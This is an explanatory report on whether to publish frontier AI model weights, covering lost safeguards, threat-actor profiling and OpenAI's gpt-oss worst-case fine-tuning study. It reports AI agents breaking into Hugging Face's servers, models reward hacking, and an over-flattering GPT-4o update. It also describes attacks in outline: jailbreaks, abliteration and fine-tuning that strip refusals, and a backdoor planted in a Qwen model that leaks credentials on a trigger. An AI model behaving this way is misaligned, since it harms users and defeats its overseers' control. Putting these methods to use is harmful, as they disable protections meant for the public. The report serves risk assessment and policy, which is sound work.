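# Deciding whether to release the weights of a frontier AI model when capabilities and safeguards are uncertain

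## What changes when model weights are published

Model weights are the numbers an AI model uses to turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts them gradually to improve the outputs, and the final weights hold whatever the model has learned, including its knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to decline certain requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for graded release of advanced models, explains that arguments about openness in AI focus on the weights because people who have them can reuse, modify or adapt the model.

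A developer can offer a trained model as a hosted model, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which connects other programs to the model. Or it can release an open-weight model by posting the weights for anyone to download, run and change. OpenAI hosts the main models behind ChatGPT, and in August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The choice matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best open-weight models now trail the closed ones by less than a year.

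Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. An open-source AI model would also come with its training code and training data, which most developers do not release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, gives Meta's Llama models as the standard example, because their licence is restrictive and Meta supplies the code for running them but not for training them. The distinction matters less for misuse, since someone who wants to retrain a model for harm does not need the original data and can ignore the licence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the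 Chinese developer Z.AI, counts publishing the weights alone as an open release.

### From internal use to public download

Hosted and open-weight release each cover part of a wider range of options. The table adapts the levels in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and adds whether the developer can still withdraw the model at each level.

| Access | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
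|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | Yes |
| One hosted application | Use the model through a website or app | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| Hosted API | Send requests from their own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a customised version on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |
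| Weights, data and code, with or without limits on use | Also study the training process | BLOOM (BigScience), with limits | No |

Fine-tuning, in the fourth row, means further training on additional data. Some arrangements fall between the rows, such as access for vetted researchers or downloads for approved users only. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) concedes that a two-way split between open and closed is crude, but places the critical boundary where the public can download the weights.

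While a model's weights remain unpublished, its developer can expand or restrict access to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (isolated research, use by employees, then release to outside customers) with a safety review before each advance. The company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it wanted more time to meet its safety standards. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a proprietary model later but cannot close an open one.

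### What the developer gives up

A developer that hosts its own model can limit how fast anyone uses it, look for abnormal activity, investigate abuse, update protections, cut off a user or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against publishing the weights of the most capable systems, observes that the developer loses all of these controls over every copy that someone downloads.

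Nobody can recall model weights once they have been downloaded. Sites such as Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing hub, can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who already has the files can keep them or post them elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month from Hugging Face alone.

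The developer also stops seeing what people do with the model. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and no findings to learn from. Even a company that hosts a model sees the requests and answers but rarely what happens afterwards.

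Much of the protection on a hosted model comes from filters, which are programs separate from the weights that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Filters work because they run on the developer's machines. Once the weights are downloaded, the person running the model chooses what software surrounds it, and Casper and colleagues call switching such filters off trivial. A developer may still do well to publish filters alongside the weights, since a company building a legitimate product will probably want them, but they won't stop someone who wants to run the model without them.

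The safeguards that remain after publication are those trained into the weights, chiefly the refusal of harmful requests, and further training can undo them. A process called "abliteration" can also remove a model's tendency to refuse, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Retraining can add harmful abilities too. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. They judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious.

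Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which at the frontier concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. They also note, however, that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else. Only one group needs to remove the safeguards, and only once, but every user needs hardware that can run a very large model. This keeps ordinary misusers out for as long as that hardware stays expensive.

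A host can respond to attacks on its model, which is an advantage over publishing the weights, but hosting does not make the model safe. Users still get past hosted models' refusals with prompts known as jailbreaks, and researchers have overridden safeguards through hosted fine-tuning services. Thieves could also take a hosted model's weights, although according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed case was publicly known as of December 2025.

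### One flaw, two models

Suppose a month after launch, an outside tester discovers that a fictional framing gets a model to explain, in working detail, how to break into a water plant's control system.

If the model is hosted, the developer can block the framing with a filter the same day. It can search any logs it has kept from the past month to find out who else used the framing, close those accounts and notify the authorities. It can then retrain the model and replace the old version. Every user gets the new version, whether or not they want it, because only the developer runs the model. If retraining fails, the developer can go back to the previous version. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, when outside evaluation found an update excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm.

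If the same flaw is in a downloaded model, the developer can train a corrected version and post it. Careful companies will install it, but neglected products built on the old version will keep the flaw. Anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old files and learn what to try from the announcement of the fix. The developer has no logs, so it cannot learn how many people have used the trick. CBS News describes a similar case. The security firm Mindgard jailbroke Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had not heard back at the time of the report. A prompt response would have helped users of Moonshot's own service but would not have changed the copies on other people's machines.

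### The two estimates behind a release

A developer deciding whether to publish therefore has to estimate two things. One is worst-case capability, the most that a capable misuser could get from the weights after modifying them. The other is safeguard durability, the amount of effort it takes to disable the protections inside the weights.

How much a model's safeguards matter depends on its capabilities. If a model stripped of every restraint would give a misuser little help, it matters little that its safeguards are fragile. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* applies this reasoning to the company's own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company held that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard once weights are public. It therefore trained versions that comply with harmful requests and tested them for uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's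 chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already have. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks, it found no new uplift, and the versions stayed comparable to open-weight models already in circulation. This kind of conclusion holds even if the safeguards fail. But it is available only for models behind the frontier, as Inkling was, and the company expects the balance to change as its models improve. If the stripped version of a model would be dangerous, the case for release depends entirely on whether its safeguards would last.

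Estimates of a hosted model's capabilities and safeguards can also be wrong, but the developer can change the deployment after launch. If users elicit more capability than testers did, the developer can add protections. If refusal training fails, filters may still block harmful outputs, and monitoring may catch the failure.

Once a model's weights are published, an underestimate of its capability persists and tends to grow. Other people keep developing better training data, tools and software for turning a model into an autonomous agent, and they can apply all of these to the old weights. The developer's estimate therefore has to hold against methods that did not exist when it ran its tests. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If the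 developer has also overestimated how durable its safeguards are, it cannot add another when one fails. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that estimates of residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards, are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and that developers should report this greater uncertainty.

Mistakenly withholding a model's weights is easier to undo than mistakenly publishing them. If a developer overestimates the danger and keeps the model hosted, release is delayed, but the developer can still publish the weights the following year, when defences may be better.

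### What open weights are good for

That delay has a downside, because open weights bring benefits that hosting cannot fully match. Some research on the inner workings of models requires the weights themselves. Thinking Machines points out that much of what the field knows about how shallow refusal training is came from people studying open models. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about bias or safety instead of taking them on trust. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own premises, so that confidential records never leave the building, and speakers of a language that commercial providers neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its reverse engineering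 as an attack. Open weights also spread control over the technology beyond a few companies and countries. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a commentator's essay of August 2026, goes further and describes them as the only way an AI can truly be its user's property.

The claim about defence is the most disputed. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, saying the opposite was at least as likely. Zhang reports early polling in which experts lean towards an advantage for attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term, because an attacker needs to succeed only once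 while defenders must cover everything. The Hugging Face episode shows that the defensive benefit exists, but a single episode cannot establish how large that benefit is compared with the harm.

### Frontier safety policies

Several large AI developers have published frontier safety policies, which set out how they will test their models for severe risks and respond to what they find. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, sixteen companies agreed to it at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025. Most of them are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or restrict release. For example, under version 2 of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "High" if it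 gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A higher level, "Critical", requires safeguards even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach that level in cybersecurity. Companies write these policies themselves and can change them. OpenAI began rewriting its own that same month, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outside checks on whether companies comply remain limited.

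Commitments to respond when a model crosses a threshold are harder to carry out for an open-weight release. The usual responses include monitoring, filtering and access controls, which a developer can apply only to a model it hosts. Version 1.1 of Meta's policy instead rules out releasing a model that reaches its "High" level.

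## Which parts of a hosted-model assessment carry over

A company that already hosts frontier models has a routine for launching a new one. It works out who might misuse the model and how, tests what the model can do, compares the results with its capability thresholds, tests its safeguards, decides whether to launch, and then monitors what users do. Once the company publishes the weights, it loses control over the running model and can no longer do this monitoring. Most of the earlier steps also depend on that control, and they fail in less obvious ways without it.

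Tse and colleagues went stage by stage through a general framework for frontier models that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They looked for procedures that work only if the developer keeps control of the model, and proposed substitutes. The table applies their approach to the six steps of the usual routine.

| Step | What the developer normally controls | Once the weights are public | What to do instead |
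|---|---|---|---|
| Identify threats | Who gets access, and with which tools | Everyone has access, including people who can retrain the model | Describe likely misusers in detail, up to teams with a developer's resources; add accidents that other people's changes could cause |
| Test capabilities | Which version of the model people use | Many versions circulate, and the developer may never see them | Test the most capable version a misuser could make |
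| Apply thresholds | The safeguards that a threshold triggers | Most of those safeguards no longer work | Keep the same list of unacceptable outcomes, but respond at a lower level of capability |
| Test safeguards | Filters, identity checks and limits on use | Anyone can leave them out | Test the protections in the weights, against people who can change the weights |
| Decide on launch | The power to restrict or withdraw the model later | That power is gone | Settle the main doubts before release, or choose a narrower form of access |
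| Monitor | Accounts and logs | Downloaded copies have neither | Watch indirect signs, such as modified copies that people post in public |

Some parts of a hosted-model assessment carry over unchanged to a decision about releasing weights. The harms to worry about are largely the same, and so are the experts who understand them. Tse and colleagues keep the general framework's "red lines", which are outcomes nobody should accept, and its "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model is approaching a red line.

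### Threats and capabilities

A developer that hosts a model can refuse some users, but one that publishes the weights supplies every kind of misuser. Tse and colleagues describe four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. The best-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own. Because the stronger groups can pass their modified versions to the weaker ones, the assessment for a weight release has to consider a novice using an expert's version of the model, a case that a hosted-model assessment rarely needs to cover.

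Vague descriptions of potential misusers lead to vague tests. Zhang found that many company policies use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them. By contrast, the policy of Magic, a small AI developer, describes someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Details like these affect how testers score a model. If it solves a hacking task once in a hundred attempts, whether that counts as a success depends on how many attempts the misuser can make. A host can cap the number, but someone running a private copy can continue for as long as they have hardware and electricity. Zhang proposes that, before testing starts, evaluators write down the imagined misuser's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

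The list of threats must also include accidents. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, so a company that adapts a model for customer service could remove protections without noticing. Products built on the same base model all inherit its flaws. Labels for AI-generated content also become unreliable, because someone running the model privately can switch off the watermark that a host could add to every output.

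Testers can put the same capability questions to any model, but they have to change which version of the model answers them. One common biology test, for example, has 322 questions about practical laboratory know-how, written by virologists with doctorates. Tse and colleagues accept that a host may test its product as customers will use it, with its instructions, refusals and monitoring in place. For open weights, they want testers to measure what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and they point out that ordinary questioning gives only a lower bound on this. Testers therefore need full access to the weights and the model's internal states.

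Passing an assessment as a hosted product therefore does not qualify a model for open-weight release. Tse and colleagues list a change in the form of release as a reason to test again, along with changes to the training data, the architecture and the tools a model can use.

### Thresholds, safeguards and the decision

Tse and colleagues argue that capability thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because there are fewer barriers between the capability and the harm.

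The general framework divides models into three zones. Models in the middle, yellow zone pose a risk that is tolerable if the developer adds protections. The standard protections, all of which a developer loses by publishing the weights, are checking customers' identities, restricting the API's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy the model.

Safeguard tests on a hosted model can give a misleading impression of the weights. In an invented example, testers send 1,000 harmful requests to a hosted service and receive five harmful answers. The model refused 695 of the requests, and a separate filter blocked its answers to another 300. Without the filter, the same model would have given 305 harmful answers, before anyone had tried to retrain it. A developer considering an open release needs separate results for the model and for the software around it, and a report on the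 complete service may not provide them.

A developer can usually launch a hosted model in the yellow zone with extra protections. For an open-weight model in that zone, Tse and colleagues recommend restricted or staged access while the developer considers whether to publish the weights at all. They reserve full publication for the green zone, where the remaining risk must be broadly acceptable for the original model and for uncensored or maliciously retrained versions. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If new evidence moves a model into the red zone after publication, the developer can only help others limit the damage.

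Uncertainty that is acceptable when hosting a model is much more serious when releasing its weights. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had tested the model extensively and warned that clear answers might soon become difficult or impossible to get. The model was still available to the public, but Anthropic hosted it and could tighten access later.

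Rules about acceptable use do little to replace monitoring. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models under a permissive software licence with a usage policy (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, warned in its 2024 study of open weights that such restrictions can be hard to enforce.

### Loss of control

Tse and colleagues cover misuse and accidents but not loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely than hosting does, and they say they will cover it if such evidence appears.

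There is a reasonable case for their choice. A model's tendencies come from its training and don't change when someone copies the file to a public website. Hosting doesn't guarantee control either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's own. *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones, so if developers learn to make closed models safe, people could use them to prepare for dangerous open ones.

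However, a developer about to publish a model needs to know whether that particular model is likely to escape control, even if a hosted model might be equally likely to. The remedies also differ, because only a host can shut down a misbehaving model everywhere. The same essay acknowledges that retraining can undo whatever an open model's creator did to prevent loss of control.

The framework is also inconsistent on this point. Its red lines include loss of control, so a developer who follows it must suspend the release of a model that crosses that line. Yet its section on identifying risks does not cover how publishing a model's weights would affect the risk of loss of control.

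Recent test results suggest that reward hacking in open-weight models deserves attention, though they do not show that openness causes it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks from the safety company Gray Swan, including one for reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot were among the worst. But two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also had high rates, at 50.9% and 62.8%. Publishing a model's weights cannot make it cheat more. More likely, some developers train against cheating less effectively than others, and several of them publish their weights.

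Mindgard's jailbreak of Kimi 2.6 gives a weaker hint. CBS News reports that the jailbroken model kept producing dangerous material without further prompting and created an assistant with even fewer restrictions. A Mindgard researcher suggested that such an agent could in theory produce a swarm of self-improving copies. That did not happen, and a model's dramatic claims to have no limits are poor evidence of what it would do. The episode does suggest that misuse and loss of control can overlap, since a person can remove a model's restraints and the model can then do more than that person asked.

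Leaving out loss of control is defensible as a judgement about the effect of openness, but developers should still test for it. A developer that already runs such tests on its hosted models can also run them on an open-weight candidate and on fine-tuned versions of it.

### What developers do in practice

Few developers have adapted their testing to open-weight models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4) for risk factors that tests designed for closed models miss. They then reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. One family satisfied all four approaches, and most satisfied none.

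The result shows how rarely developers test a model with the consequences of releasing its weights in mind. The computing power required may be part of the reason. Casper and colleagues note that tests involving deliberate tampering are particularly hard to run on large numbers of models because fine-tuning takes so much of it. The other 36 families were not necessarily dangerous, however. Some may have been too weak for the gaps in testing to matter, and the total does not show how many.

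Zhang compared the published policies of twelve developers as of 21 April 2026 and found that the companies most prominent in the comparison mainly build closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published descriptions of the misusers they were guarding against.

Two leading companies address weight release in their policies through a general instruction to testers. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, tells testers to approximate the high end of what misusers would attempt and to match their effort to "the level of expected access". Version 2 of Meta's policy, from April 2026, similarly tells them to assume adversaries whose abilities fit the way Meta deploys the model, including their money, computing power and access to laboratories. Under either policy, publishing the weights should lead to harder tests, because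 a misuser with the weights can do more.

But wording like this leaves much to judgement, and companies have interpreted it differently. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. When Meta published the weights of its Code World Model under an earlier version of its policy, it left such fine-tuning out of its assessment because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is harder to defend because experts sometimes share their work, which non-experts can then use.

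In version 3 of its policy, from September 2025, Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources, and so are unlikely to be able to steal a model the way a cybercrime syndicate might. This argument works only while the weights are private, because anyone can download published weights.

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights closed. Version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, describes misusers ranging from individuals with an undergraduate science degree to moderately resourced teams with expert support. An assessment of an open release could use the same descriptions, but its tests would have to give each group the weights rather than an account on Anthropic's service.

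### The same standard with different tests

A company can apply the same risk standard to every model and still need different tests for each form of release. People who ask whether open-weight models should face "the same assessment" as hosted ones often confuse the standard, which sets how much risk is acceptable, with the tests, which provide evidence of how much risk there is.

Suppose a model would raise a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 1% to 5%, and the developer will accept an average rise of at most one percentage point among the people who try. If the developer hosts the model and its safeguards stop nine out of ten of these people from getting any help, the average rise is 0.4 points, which is acceptable. But if it publishes the weights and misusers remove the safeguards, the average rise is the full four points, which exceeds the limit. The developer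 can therefore judge the hosted launch mainly by testing whether its safeguards stop nine people in ten, but for the open release it needs an accurate measurement of the 5%, which it can get only by testing a version of the model that no longer refuses.

An open-weight model carries more risk than a hosted model with identical capabilities, so using the same capability threshold for both means accepting more risk from open-weight releases.

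A company can keep its risk standard and change its tests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It tested whether a version of the model that it had fine-tuned to do harm could reach the "High" level in its existing policy. METR (2025) reviewed the quality of this method and noted that the experiments covered biological and chemical risk and cybersecurity risk, two of the three kinds that the policy tracks. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI still had to decide how much risk to accept.

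### Positions on how to treat open weights

Tse et al. and Paskov et al. both want evaluations designed specifically for open weights. *Beyond the Binary* supports openness where developers can manage the risks responsibly, but warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for stronger safeguards, a society better able to withstand misuse, and standards with clear thresholds for open release.

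Opponents of treating open-weight models differently worry that the models will be penalised. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that US rules penalising them would hand leadership in open models to other countries. This is a fair objection to a rule that restricts every open-weight model regardless of what it can do. It applies less to a requirement to test open-weight models differently, because a weak model should pass those tests easily.

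In the United States, open-weight models currently seem to get less scrutiny than hosted ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, and argues that it should include them. Including them would be an improvement, provided that the reviewers test what the models could do after people modify them.

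Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, dated October 2026. The companies write that an AI system's risk depends on the model, what people use it for and the safeguards around it, as well as on its openness. They list five categories of risk, including cybersecurity and bias, and 30 more specific types. The guidance is for organisations that run open-weight models themselves, which may have to supply the protections that a host would otherwise provide.

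They advise organisations to check a cryptographic signature before testing a model's behaviour, to confirm that their file matches the one the developer published. A hosted assessment has little reason to include this step. Relying on behaviour alone can mislead, as the security company ProjectDiscovery showed when it used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool, it handed over a project's credentials once the trigger appeared. Developers can help by signing their files so that users such as hospitals and banks can check which model they are running.

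This guidance helps only organisations that want their safeguards to work. Microsoft and NVIDIA are right that the same model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. But a developer that publishes weights cannot choose the settings, so it has to consider the worst realistic ones.

NVIDIA published its letter against prohibition, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, in July 2026 in response to a possible ban. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of research by the analyst firm RedMonk, the White House had hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Google and OpenAI signed a day after the first signatories, and 235 companies had signed by that weekend. The signatories argue that closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying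 on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated" risk.

Even if the signatories are right that governments should allow open weights, some models may be too dangerous for a company to release. Anthropic did not call for a ban either. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, it said it supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". The essay describes this position as ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If they do, Anthropic's condition could soon exclude every leading open-weight model, depending on what counts as dangerous and how much proof the company wants.

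The signatories and Anthropic disagree most about what to do while the evidence is unclear. A model with uncertain risks would be released if restrictions require demonstrated risk, but withheld if release requires showing that dangerous capabilities are absent. The essay argues that governments, at least, should wait before restricting release, on the grounds that politicians react quickly once misuse causes visible harm and that pushing for restrictions earlier would probably fail. It accepts that waiting could go wrong with biological weapons, because attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that a very large attack might become possible before a small one had served as a warning.

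## Estimating what the weights can do after modification

To estimate worst-case capability, testers modify a model the way a misuser would and then measure what it can do. They must first decide which misuser to imitate, because a lone amateur and a funded laboratory would do very different things with the same weights.

### Whom to imitate

Zhang describes a misuser by six attributes and divides each into four or five tiers. The last column of the table applies the scheme to one of Zhang's examples, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone.

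| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The graduate researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into an existing product | Invents methods nobody thought possible | Runs a model on their own equipment (2 of 5) |
| Prior knowledge of the subject | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Has some specific expertise and can plan an approach (3 of 5) |
| Organisation | One person or a handful | An institution of 100 or more | Alone (1 of 5) |
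| Infrastructure | What any member of the public can get | Large permanent facilities | A shared university laboratory (2 of 4) |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Under $1,000 (1 of 5) |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | One to six months (4 of 5) |

This person already knows a lot of biology, so a model that supplies textbook facts would add little. Zhang suggests it might help more with planning and logistics. Tests for this profile should therefore use long planning tasks, and any human participants should have doctorates rather than be second-year undergraduates. Zhang's other example, a group of five criminal hackers, has the opposite strengths. They have money and are good with AI tools but know little about their target, so testers should measure how well the model fills in that knowledge. A policy that called both "moderately capable actors" would not show that they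 need different tests.

A profile also determines how much retraining the testers should do and how much computing power they should use. Zhang compares writing the profile down in advance to medical researchers registering their analysis plans before a trial. Without a written profile, a developer could decide after seeing the results that it had been concerned only about amateurs.

The scheme is still a proposal, and applying it takes judgement. Zhang's tier for the graduate researcher implies someone who runs their own models, but the description is of someone with little experience beyond consumer chat products. That mismatch could change the assessment of a hosted model, but it matters less for an open-weight model because other people can do the technical work.

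### How one group's work reaches everyone else

Tse and colleagues argue that the way their four groups of misusers interact matters more than what any one group can do alone. This is because the results of fine-tuning are saved in a file. A professional team may need engineers, specialist data and months of work to retrain a model, but anyone who downloads the modified weights can run them with the same free software as the original, without having the data or understanding the training.

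Zhang cites Oftedal's analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning would cost $1 million to $10 million. Almost none of those plotters could have paid for that, but a group with a similar budget could download a fine-tuned model for free if someone else posted it.

They would still need a machine to run it on, but for some models that is a low barrier. OpenAI compressed the weights of gpt-oss-120b so that the model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Zhang puts the purchase price of such a processor at about $40,000. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory, which is common in laptops.

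For a realistic worst case, testers should therefore assume the technical skill of the strongest group that might share its modified weights, and the knowledge, equipment, money and patience of the person who would use them. Downloading the weights does not provide those resources, so sharing probably adds more to the danger in hacking, where software can do most of the work, than in biology, where the user also needs a laboratory and hands-on skill.

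### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI imitated a strong adversary of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It had already tested the version it planned to release and found it below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework in all three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It then asked whether an adversary could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

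Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. This adversary is in the second-highest tier on Zhang's scales for both technical sophistication and money. Wallace and colleagues did not specify how many people would work for the adversary or for how long, which are two of Zhang's six attributes.

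The team used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs the trainer wants. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, using the same system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and few outsiders would have had a system as good.

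For biology, the team trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialist data from public and internal sources. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team created extra training examples by inserting errors into real procedures. They then ran four main tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
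|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that rarely appears in print | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts |
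| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in 52 procedures that are not available online | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below the experts |

The released version scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, which suggests that the specialist data contributed less.

They also compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge test and did worse on the other three. OpenAI's model card puts o3 first on every biology test where it reports a leader, including the tacit-knowledge test. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the released version, which may explain the disagreement. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on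 biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average.

The team also checked whether reducing the biology data in the original training had made the model weaker at biology. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. The two did about equally well on biology once the team had removed o4-mini's refusals. Halving the data had apparently made little difference, so someone trying to misuse gpt-oss might gain little by training it on the removed data.

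### The cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together.

The training achieved little. On professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error, and three percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the simulated attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues report some successes with hints, but OpenAI's model card reports none.

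The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either. The model did not try to use it in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. The team also tried training on examples of successful solutions, and having the model propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

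Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues think this is why more training on hacking did not help. It is also a reason for caution about the low scores. People keep improving the software that runs models as agents, and better software could correct some of these failures in the published weights without further training in cybersecurity.

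### The comparison with other open models and the decision

To answer the second question, the team compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a hosted product that appears to run on DeepSeek R1, to see what an open model might do with a browser.

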